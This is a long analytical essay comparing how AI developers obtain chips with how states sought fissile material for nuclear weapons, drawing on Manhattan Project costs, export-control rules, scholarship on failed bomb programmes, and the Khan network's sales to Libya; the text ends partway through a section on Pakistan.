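# Buying chips and making fissile material: how far AI's semiconductor supply resembles the nuclear fuel cycle

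## What must a bomb programme and an AI developer each obtain?

The nuclear fuel cycle is the chain of steps from mining uranium to making, using and sometimes reprocessing nuclear fuel. Power companies rely on it for electricity, but some of its plants can also produce the fissile material a nuclear weapon needs, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a different industrial chain, which supplies AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The chips provide a developer with compute, the amount of calculation available to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compared the two chains and found the analogy suggestive but imperfect. Both take heavy investment and yield something with safe and harmful uses.

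States that wanted nuclear weapons usually had to carry out the hardest industrial step themselves, while AI developers buy the result of the hardest manufacturing in their field. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021) describes collecting enough fissile material as "the most difficult step for would-be proliferators". Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that companies send their chip designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, instead of trying to reproduce its expertise. Those companies are chip designers, though, and an AI developer is usually further down the supply chain.

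### Two routes to fissile material

Natural uranium is a poor starting point because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form whose atoms split easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Mining companies dig the ore out, or dissolve the uranium underground and pump up the solution. A mill then concentrates the uranium into a powder called yellowcake. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The nuclear fuel cycle*, a ton of ore typically yields one to four pounds of yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which can enter an enrichment plant as a gas.

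Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. In 2023, when the agency last updated its account, the only enrichment plant operating in the United States used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines linked together in large numbers. Power reactors generally run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. DIIS's *What is the Nuclear Fuel Cycle?*, a primer from the Danish Institute for International Studies, puts the lower limit of highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent and weapon-grade uranium usually above 90 per cent. A bomb programme that relies on enrichment needs the enrichment plant's output itself, while a power company sends its low-enriched uranium to a fuel factory, which presses it into pellets and seals them in metal rods.

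On the second route, a state needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Some of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium in the reactor's core. The operator then removes the used fuel, and the reprocessing plant separates out the plutonium chemically.

The United States took both routes at once during the Second World War because each depended on unproven processes. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos designed the bombs. The two production sites did not have enough material for the first weapons until mid-1945.

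Why can one enrichment plant serve either reactors or weapons? Some arithmetic helps. Take a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven of them uranium-235, and imagine a perfect plant that never loses one of the seven. To reach 4 per cent, the plant has to strip away about 825 of the other atoms. To go from there to 90 per cent, it has to strip away only about 167 more. Real plants are less tidy, but the lesson holds: most of the sorting is over by the time uranium is fit for a power station. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* makes the same point in terms of time and resources, and it is the reason that analysts talk about "breakout time", the time a country with an existing enrichment plant would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. (The weapon itself takes further technology.)

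This overlap explains a standard piece of non-proliferation advice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) recommends encouraging states to buy reactor fuel on the international market so that they do not acquire their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. Buying is therefore normal in the nuclear field too, but no open market sells bomb material to a state that wants bombs. Part of the contrast between a bomb programme and an AI developer is that one needs a forbidden good and the other a lawful one, which would be true even if enriching uranium and making chips were equally hard.

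### From chip design to training run

The chip chain starts with a designer, which produces a set of plans. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and by Epoch AI's figures it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and more than 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design AI chips. Broadcom, another American chip company, has a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

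The plans go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms to sell. Nearly all the world's AI chips pass through the largest foundry, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, though it is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC buys its most complex machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is their only maker. These machines perform EUV lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC uses them and much other equipment to turn discs of silicon, called wafers, into logic chips, the part of the product that does the calculating.

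To become an AI chip, a logic chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory and ship it to TSMC. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how TSMC then sets the logic chip and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four leading American designers spent on chip components.

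The chips are then built into servers. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its final products, which customers typically receive as whole racks or large parts of them. A data-centre operator installs the racks, supplies power and cooling, and links the chips into a cluster so that many can work on one task. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a frontier project may need hundreds of thousands of chips.

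The AI developer's own work on the hardware starts only then. In a training run, the developer feeds very large amounts of data through a model on the cluster, and the model learns from the data. Sastry and colleagues count compute, which the chips provide, as one of three technical inputs, alongside data and algorithms, with skilled people necessary for all three.

An AI developer may never own a chip. Model makers use Nvidia's systems in cloud companies' data centres. *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will get access from 2027, through Broadcom, to around 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Google's chips. Broadcom, Google, TSMC and the memory makers stand between Anthropic and the lithography machines used to make the chips.

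Companies throughout the chip supply chain buy the hard part from others, and AI developers are the last in that chain. Nvidia had about 42,000 employees at the end of its 2026 financial year, 31,000 of them in research and development, but it relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. It says this lets it "avoid many of the significant costs and risks" of owning factories. TSMC, in turn, does not build lithography machines. Civil nuclear fuel has a similar division of labour. World Nuclear News' *Uranium and the nuclear fuel cycle* notes that companies all over the world carry out the various steps. A weapons programme differs because it has to bring the sensitive steps under one government's control.

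### How an American rule applies in Taiwan and the Netherlands

Because the chain has so many sellers, governments can intervene at many points. They do so mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before specified goods or services go to specified buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips and chip-making equipment. In February 2026, for instance, Nvidia received a licence to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to particular customers in China. For the most sensitive nuclear exports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls reactor equipment and the Department of Energy controls technology for producing fissile material.

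The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over goods that leave an American port, but also over a factory in Taiwan. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything inside the United States, every American-made item anywhere in the world, and foreign goods with enough American content. A foreign machine comes under the rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of the few countries that Washington restricts most heavily. For most destinations, a $100 million European machine with $20 million of controlled American parts would ordinarily not be covered on this test. For certain chip-making equipment going to China, however, the threshold is zero, so a single American chip of a listed type brings the machine under the rules, subject to some exemptions.

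Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also considers how a foreign factory made its goods, even when they contain nothing American. The rule covers specified goods that come directly from American technology or software. It also covers the output of a foreign plant if the plant, or any major component of it, is itself a product of such technology. BIS (2022) defined a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and treats equipment used at any production stage as essential. One American-derived tool on a production line in Taiwan can therefore bring the wafers that pass through it under American rules. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* confirms that this includes unfinished wafers.

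Whether an item that comes under the rules needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who is buying it. One version of the foreign direct product rule, for example, applies only if the manufacturer knows that a company on a particular American list is involved in the deal or will use the goods. But the controls can have a large effect on a company that falls within them. After American controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, Huawei's AI chips came to depend on a separate manufacturing chain, and they made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

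American export rules can also cover chip-making equipment from the Netherlands. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created new foreign direct product rules for such equipment, along with controls on some high-bandwidth memory. Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024), a law firm's note, explains that in sales involving certain listed companies, a foreign machine can meet the test if it contains a chip that another factory made with a tool derived from American technology. Any modern production machine probably contains chips, so the test is very broad, but there are exceptions, some of them deliberate. For one class of equipment, BIS drops the zero threshold if the exporting country already has the item on its own control list. The United States therefore controls Dutch machines partly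 through the Dutch government, and its own rule is in some cases a backstop.

### Product, plant and skill

In both fields, a buyer may want a finished product, such as reactor fuel or an AI chip. It may want the plant that makes the product, such as a centrifuge hall or a chip factory with ASML's machines in it. Or it may want the skill to run the plant, much of which is tacit knowledge that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A seller can ship a product and, with more difficulty, a plant, but the buyer has to develop the skill in its own workforce or bring in people who already have it.

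Libya's nuclear programme shows that a state can have a willing seller and still doubt that it can use the goods. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official who ran a smuggling network, offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in 1984. Libya did not pursue the deal because it felt that it lacked the scientific and industrial capacity for an enrichment programme. Its deals with Khan from 1995 onwards did lead to deliveries of centrifuge technology. In the mid-1980s Libya had also obtained design documents for reprocessing facilities, but inspectors found that these left out core parts of the projects, and they found no sign that any equipment had followed. The explanation for 1984 is Libya's own, given more than twenty years later and after inspectors had caught gaps in its earlier story, but it is still a telling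 admission for a government to make.

Sastry and colleagues likewise note that, historically, access to weapon designs has often not been enough for a state to build a weapon. They point out that AI differs because a trained model is a file. Anyone who obtains a copy can use it without repeating the training, given moderate expertise and the much smaller amount of compute needed to run it. A company that wants to train its own frontier models still needs the training compute.

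In chipmaking, it is harder for outsiders to distinguish the role of equipment from that of skill. Intel has an EUV machine from ASML, yet TSMC still makes nearly all leading AI chips. This is consistent with the machine being easier to acquire than the skill, but price, capacity and long-standing customer relationships could also keep orders in Taiwan.

A buyer who acquires only the product has to keep buying it. Reactor operators replace about a third of the core every 12 to 24 months. Chips last longer, and old ones still work, unlike spent fuel. But Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore return to much the same few suppliers every few years.

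## Was making fissile material the hardest task for states seeking the bomb?

A company that buys AI chips avoids an industrial burden, because someone else plans, staffs and coordinates the factory and maintains the quality of its output. This makes AI developers different from states seeking the bomb only if making fissile material was a heavy burden for those states, and heavier than the rest of the work. It clearly was in 1945. Engineers later found a much smaller and cheaper way to enrich uranium, but most of the states that began bomb programmes from 1970 onwards still failed, so the size of the plant cannot fully explain why states failed.

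### What the Manhattan Project spent

The Manhattan Project had cost the United States $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings, an American research institute, published the cost of each site, and the historian Wellerstein (2013) calculated each site's share of the total in *The price of the Manhattan Project*.

| Site | Work | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | Mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
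| of which K-25 | Gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| of which Y-12 | Electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Everything else | Raw materials, research, overheads, heavy water | 237 | 13% |

Wellerstein concludes that some 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants for making fissile material. The Army was in a hurry and paid for several methods at once in case some of them failed, so a government that picked one method that worked would have spent far less. Even so, the Hanford plutonium plant alone cost more than five times as much as Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and the K-25 uranium enrichment plant cost nearly seven times as much. A single route would therefore still have cost far more than the design work.

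The workforce was weighted just as heavily toward making fissile material. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put the project's peak workforce at 125,310 in June 1944, of whom Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand at most. According to the National Park Service, Y-12 alone had 22,000 workers at its own peak, and many of its operators were young women just out of high school.

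Managers at Hanford also had to keep replacing builders, because turnover averaged 20 per cent a month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project before the bombs were ready.

Money and headcount measure the size of a job rather than its difficulty, and Los Alamos faced problems that nobody had solved before. But the issue here is organisation, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, gave industry much of the credit for that. He told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein thinks the same point explains Germany's failure. German scientists did not understand much less, but Germany never came close to turning their knowledge into industrial production.

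### The companies that ran the plants

The Army could not build and run such plants itself, so it hired companies that could. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, approached DuPont, a large chemical and munitions manufacturer, in the autumn of 1942. DuPont's directors were reluctant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Nobody knew whether a reactor would run at high power, or whether anyone could separate the plutonium afterwards. DuPont also still resented accusations that it had profiteered from the First World War.

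Groves appealed to patriotism, and DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, it also vowed to leave the bomb business after the war. (It did not stay away for long. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont had signed up to build the hydrogen bomb plant for another dollar.)

DuPont handled the work through a new unit in its existing Explosives Department, according to SNAC's archival guide *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Company. Atomic Energy Division*. Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer, headed the unit's research side and carried information between the physicists in Chicago and DuPont's engineers in Delaware. He later recalled that the physicists "had not the remotest concept" of how much work such a plant would take. DuPont hired more than 50,000 workers for Hanford.

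Tennessee Eastman ran the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge from 1943 to 1947, when Union Carbide took over, according to EECAP's *Y-12 Plant*. Union Carbide already operated K-25, for which Kellex had been the main contractor. The K-25 building covered 44 acres and stretched nearly a mile from end to end. Construction took less than two years, according to the K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee*.

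The companies brought administrative practices as well as engineers. According to the history kept by the Manhattan District, the Army body in charge, Tennessee Eastman brought a complete wage and salary scale from its plants in nearby towns, and the other industrial contractors at the site largely adopted it. The Army got most of its scientists and supervisors through contracts with universities and firms, or by asking employers to release them.

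The government added money and compulsion. The project had first call on labour under the wartime priority system. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission made other employers release theirs, including some who were doing urgent war work and protested. A separate scheme let the project borrow electricians for ninety days at a time.

The United States bought industrial expertise even for the Manhattan Project, the usual example of a state making its own bomb material. It could not buy the material or a working plant, because neither existed, so it hired companies such as DuPont to apply their general expertise to a new task. Most of the states that tried later had no such company and would have had to build up that expertise as well.

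### Why did later programmes do worse?

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that the bomb became harder to build even as industry spread and the physics became public. If the plants were the main obstacle, it should have become easier. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews with a reply from Hymans, lays out his count. Seven states began bomb projects between the 1940s and the 1960s: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. All seven succeeded, in seven years on average.

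When Hymans was writing, ten states had tried to build the bomb since 1970. Three had succeeded (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) and six had failed (Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria). Iran's outcome was still open, so three successes in nine finished attempts is perhaps a fairer count than three in ten. The average time rose to about seventeen years, but that average rests on very few cases, and South Africa was fairly quick.

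In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) blames bad management for the slowdown in nuclear weapons programmes. He argues that scientists and engineers work mainly from professional pride, and that a nuclear project runs well when the state gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work, and wins their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national feeling. He considers rewards and threats from above a poor substitute, and argues that programmes became less productive the harder politicians pushed for a bomb. He gives international efforts against proliferation only some of the credit for the slowdown.

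Hymans argues that how much rulers meddle depends on the kind of state they run. In a neopatrimonial state, which works through the ruler's personal power rather than through rules and professional offices, little stops the ruler from sacking a manager or changing the plan on a whim. In what he calls a legal-rational state, a term he takes from the sociologist Max Weber, institutions restrain the leader. Most of the states that tried for the bomb after 1970 were closer to the neopatrimonial type.

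The evidence fits this less neatly than the headline figures suggest. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, points out that the Soviet Union was neopatrimonial when it built its bomb, but its programme was the second most efficient in history. He also lists the ten bomb-seeking states that score low on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Four of them got the bomb: China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Korea, which is not on the list, failed to get it.

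Hymans replies that the index is crude, that India in the 1960s and 1970s really had strong institutions, and that institutions create tendencies which an exceptional person can overcome. His example is General Nie Rongzhen, who shielded China's nuclear scientists from Mao's party-state. These answers are reasonable, but if one person can rescue a programme, it is harder to predict its success from the kind of state running it.

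There are rival explanations too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, the year Hymans uses to divide his cases. Fuhrmann adds that some leaders wanted the bomb more than others, and that it is hard to explain the speed of the Manhattan Project without mentioning the war. He thinks the case studies may persuade readers that management matters without showing how much it matters compared with other factors.

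Hymans's figures are also of limited use for the comparison with AI chips because they count whole bomb projects, which can fail at any stage or because a government loses interest. The figures are evidence that later states found organisation hard, but they do not by themselves show that fissile material was the hard part. Showing that requires looking at a programme that got stuck at that stage.

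### Iraq's attempt to copy Oak Ridge

Iraq is the most useful case because in the 1980s it tried a version of the electromagnetic method that the Americans had used at Y-12. Operators give uranium atoms an electric charge and send them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more, so the two kinds of uranium land in different containers. The Americans called their machines calutrons. The principle is simple, but each machine collects very little, which is why Y-12 needed so many machines and so many people.

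Iraq never produced enough material for a bomb, and scholars disagree about why. In Hymans's account, as summarised in a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), the project was making slow progress until political interference set it back. In May 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, took control. He disrupted the administration and abruptly dropped the electromagnetic method in favour of gas centrifuges. He then tried to make up the lost time by buying equipment on the black market, which exposed the programme to foreign scrutiny.

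Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the roundtable, reads the same evidence differently. He notes that Saddam left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they achieved little. He puts much of the blame on the project's own scientific manager, Jafar Dhia Jafar. Jafar insisted on building the process around a device called a Penning ionisation gauge, even though the calutron was already proven. He also kept his teams apart and restricted what they could tell each other. Iraq was also short of technical staff and had a weak industrial base.

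Kampani concludes more generally that rulers, who are not experts, have more trouble judging whether their scientists are any good than motivating them. Well-organised scientific systems handle this by having specialists check each other's work, but a secret programme cuts itself off from such checks. Nobody with the authority to overrule Jafar could easily have known that he had chosen badly.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, offers another account in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. She studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes from the bottom up and found regimes that were often chaotic and inefficient internally. On her account, dictators like Saddam weaken state institutions to keep power in their own hands, which leaves them few means of setting up or managing technically complex projects. A ruler can therefore damage a weapons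 programme without meddling in the laboratory, because he has already weakened the offices that would have supervised it.

Kampani and Braut-Hegghammer's explanation fits the dates better, at least for the years before 1987. Kamel cannot have caused problems that existed before then, and the six years from 1981 to 1987 are nearly as long as the early nuclear powers needed, on average, for an entire bomb project. Hymans's explanation fits the later years better, and he says himself that political control became suffocating only once Kamel arrived.

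Kampani also asks why the same Iraqi regime managed to produce ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. This is a problem for Hymans, as Kampani intends, but it also bears on whether making fissile material was the hardest task. If Iraq could organise those programmes but not enrichment, then enrichment was probably more demanding, unless the other programmes had more foreign help or higher priority.

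Iraq's centrifuge effort went somewhat better. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how it floundered at first. With help from several disaffected German engineers, the Iraqis then built a modified version of an old European design, which they were testing just before the war of January 1991. They reached that stage in less than four years, during the period when Hymans thinks political control was at its worst.

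### How the centrifuge shrank the job

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote that article, has made the most direct case against the idea that enrichment requires a giant industrial effort. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or export-controlled goods.

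The physics explains most of the change. A gaseous diffusion plant like K-25 pumps uranium hexafluoride through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross very slightly faster. A centrifuge spins the same gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a separation factor, which Wood and colleagues give as at most 1.004 for diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges.

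This small difference per stage greatly changes how many stages a plant needs. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 to every 993 of uranium-238, and weapon-grade uranium at 90 per cent has nine to one, so the ratio must grow nearly 1,300-fold. That takes about 40 centrifuge stages at 1.2 per stage, or about 1,800 diffusion stages at 1.004. The calculation is idealised because it leaves out how much material each stage can handle, but it agrees with the 30 to 40 stages that Wood and colleagues give for early centrifuges. A centrifuge plant also uses less power, about 160 watts per square metre of floor against 10,000 for diffusion.

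The effect on the workforce was dramatic. K-25 employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. (A state that wanted a large arsenal quickly would need a bigger plant, of course.)

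Kemp supports this with a study of 21 past centrifuge programmes, for which he interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, reports his main finding that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks many or most of today's developing countries could find the same resources, and that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s.

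Some of his best evidence comes from the American government's tests. In the late 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, paid Union Carbide to develop it further and find out how easily other countries might do the same. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had mastered the machine, learned to make every component in-house, and run a linked set of centrifuges at 80 per cent efficiency.

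This is strong evidence that the work needs few people, but weaker evidence about what an inexperienced country could do, since Union Carbide had been running enrichment plants at Oak Ridge since the war and its team could build on Zippe's work. In 1960 the company's own analysts estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about 5 years to produce highly enriched uranium by centrifuge, and a non-industrial one such as Egypt about 8 years with outside help.

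In 1964 they raised the first figure to 8 years, or 5 for a country with some knowledge of American progress. They now thought that the least industrial countries could not develop centrifuges on their own, and would need about 9 years even with foreign advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of American work. Kemp would answer that those countries have become far more capable since 1964 while the basic centrifuge has stayed the same, and he is surely right about that.

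Kemp conceded to MIT News' *3 Questions* that "there is still a hard part", which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held them back. He expects this to stop only a small subset of future attempts, but Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer describe the same obstacle, even though they studied rulers and he studied machines.

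Kemp finds 14 successes and Hymans finds three because Kemp counts countries that developed centrifuges, while Hymans counts countries that set out to build a bomb. Kemp's successes include Italy and Sweden, which never went on to build a weapon, so 14 out of 21 is not a success rate for bomb programmes. Some of Kemp's countries were also rich industrial states that nobody would expect to struggle.

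According to Kemp, the technical barrier to making fissile material fell in the 1970s and 1980s. Hymans finds that states seeking the bomb succeeded far less often in those same decades. If both are right, something other than technical difficulty was stopping most of them. Hymans thinks it was management. Kemp puts more weight on motives, and says that most countries able to build a bomb have preferred good relations with the rest of the world.

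### Was reprocessing as demanding?

A state that chooses plutonium has no use for centrifuges, but it has to reprocess used reactor fuel, which is difficult for different reasons. The two forms of uranium are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. Because used fuel is intensely radioactive, however, operators have to do this by remote control from behind heavy shielding.

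The Hanford separation plant, known as T-Plant, shows what the first attempt involved. DuPont, which designed it, first built a pilot reactor, X-10, at Oak Ridge, starting in February 1943 and finishing in ten months. A remote-controlled plant next to it extracted plutonium from the reactor's uranium slugs. DuPont then scaled the process up at Hanford, where workers had to manage toxic chemicals and hazardous liquids and gases under high pressure.

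According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, DuPont drew the design staff from its research centre, the Experimental Station. The company was unusually well prepared for T-Plant because it had recently turned nylon from laboratory chemistry into a mass-market product, using a continuous process in which ingredients went in at one end and nylon came out at the other.

Reprocessing was probably a smaller job than wartime enrichment. Hanford cost about a third as much as Oak Ridge, even counting its reactors as well as its separation plants. Centrifuges changed the comparison. The National Security Archive reports that by 1960, Atomic Energy Commission staff rated the centrifuge "slightly more attractive" than the plutonium route for a country seeking a bomb. Reactors had a proven record, but they needed more specialised equipment, labour and uranium, and they were hard to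 hide.

Those officials were judging the whole route, however, and much of their objection was to the reactor. T-Plant is also weak evidence of how hard reprocessing alone was, because one of the world's most capable chemical companies built it with wartime government funding. A state with weaker industry would presumably have found reprocessing harder, but it is difficult to tell from a single plant how much harder.

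### The answer depends on the date and the method

Enriching uranium in the 1940s was clearly harder than the other work needed to build a bomb. Producing fissile material took most of the Manhattan Project's money and nearly all of its people, and the Army needed several of America's largest companies to do it. Producing plutonium was also the hardest task, if one counts the reactor and the reprocessing plant together.

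For centrifuge programmes from about the 1970s onwards, the claim that making fissile material was the hardest task holds only in a weaker form. Wood, Glaser and Kemp called it the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon in a 2008 article, and six years later Kemp argued that nearly any state could do it. Both statements can be true, because the hardest step can still be one that most states could manage. But the kind of difficulty had changed. A government now needed a few dozen competent people, a sensible choice of method and someone able to judge the work, rather than tens of thousands of workers or a company like DuPont. Iraq had trouble with the last two of these requirements even while Saddam was leaving its scientists alone.

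## Did buying enrichment equipment spare states the work of mastering it?

Several states that lacked skilled engineers, or anyone able to judge their work, tried to buy centrifuges that somebody else had already made to work. The purchases helped them much less than one might expect. From about 1987 until 2003 they could order from the network around Abdul Qadeer Khan, which by the end was offering something close to a complete enrichment plant. Libya placed the biggest order but never enriched any uranium.

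### What Khan's network sold

Khan learned about uranium enrichment in the Netherlands, where he worked as a metallurgist for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes how his employers asked him to translate secret design documents because he knew the languages. He had 16 days alone with the documents. At the end of 1975 he went home to Pakistan, probably taking centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) suggests that the list may have been worth more than the designs.

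At first Khan bought only for Pakistan. He later said that European companies "literally begged us to buy their equipment". The Dutch government asked two firms not to deliver 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes, but it had no export ban to enforce, and the firms delivered them. In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many parts as Pakistan needed because he was becoming a supplier himself. Western intelligence agencies reportedly could not understand the extra orders. His laboratory was also moving to better centrifuges, which left him with old ones to sell.

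Khan's network sold drawings, parts, whole centrifuges (often second-hand), the names of suppliers, and advice for customers who could not get their equipment to run. Separate workshops made different parts, and probably only a few people in each knew what the parts were for. Dubai was the centre for shipping and payments. In the network's later years Khan acted as a broker, and the goods did not have to pass through Pakistan.

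Iran was Khan's first known customer. He confessed to selling to North Korea as well, though North Korea denies buying enrichment technology from him. According to documents that came to light in 1995, he also made an offer to Iraq, which declined because it feared an American trap. Iraq and Pakistan both dispute the documents. American officials valued Libya's deal at $100 million.

### Twenty years of Libyan purchases

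The fullest record of what Libya got for its money is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Libya first hired a foreign expert, who worked with its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they did not produce a working centrifuge in that time. In 1984 Libya judged that it was not ready for Khan's centrifuges. It bought design information from him in 1991 but decided that it had paid too much. The United Nations then imposed an embargo, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

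Libya went back to Khan in 1995 and two years later received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200. It did not successfully test a single centrifuge until October 2000, even though the delivery should have saved it most of the development work. It then started to install three linked sets of centrifuges, 92 machines in all, but had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons.

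At about the time of that first successful test, Libya ordered 5,000 more advanced centrifuges, and later raised the order to 10,000. The network used suppliers and shippers in 13 countries to fill the order. Parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled a complete machine. Libya had also bought a precision workshop to support the programme at home. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the advanced parts and the workshop were all still in their boxes when inspectors examined them in January 2004.

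Libya had little reason to unpack the boxes of centrifuge parts, because the machines lacked their main component. The workshop is harder to excuse, because it had been in Libya for about two years. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's account in War on the Rocks suggests that the country had long struggled to use imported equipment. Libyan staff left some of it unopened because they feared the fluctuating mains voltage would damage it. Other equipment broke, and nobody knew how to repair it. Sand clogged the pipes of the country's Soviet research reactor because the operators could not filter the cooling water.

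Staffing was an even bigger problem. Scientists often did not turn up for work, and Libya had so few that the regime could not afford to sack them. It hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian, but some of the Egyptians went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt. Braut-Hegghammer traces much of this to Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, who had dismantled most of the state's institutions during the 1970s. Buying centrifuges did not give Libya the university system or reliable power grid it needed to use them.

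Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003, partly because it had failed technically. Libya also wanted an end to sanctions and isolation, and it had been discussing a deal before the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it that October. Its leaders may not have known how badly the work was going. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several of them for the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, and both Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme told her that Libya had been five years from a weapon. She considers this clearly unrealistic. If they believed it, Libya had spent two decades buying equipment and still had nobody who could tell its leaders whether the equipment worked.

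### How the other buyers fared

Pakistan also bought equipment abroad on a large scale, and by the mid-1980s, within a decade of Khan's return, it had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. But Pakistan started from a much stronger position than Libya. It had founded its atomic energy commission in 1956, sent many scientists and engineers to train in the United States and Western Europe, and run a power reactor since 1971. It also had Khan himself, who had been inside a centrifuge plant.

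Even so, the plant at Kahuta was not fully working until 1984. Breivik and Toft attribute this to technical difficulties "for which a solution could not be bought". Politicians wanted the bomb quickly, the staff put speed ahead of precision, and the centrifuges broke down. Clary cites a Western intelligence official who said such breakdowns had devastated the first linked sets of centrifuges within five years. Chinese technicians worked at Kahuta in the early 1980s, but how much they contributed is uncertain.

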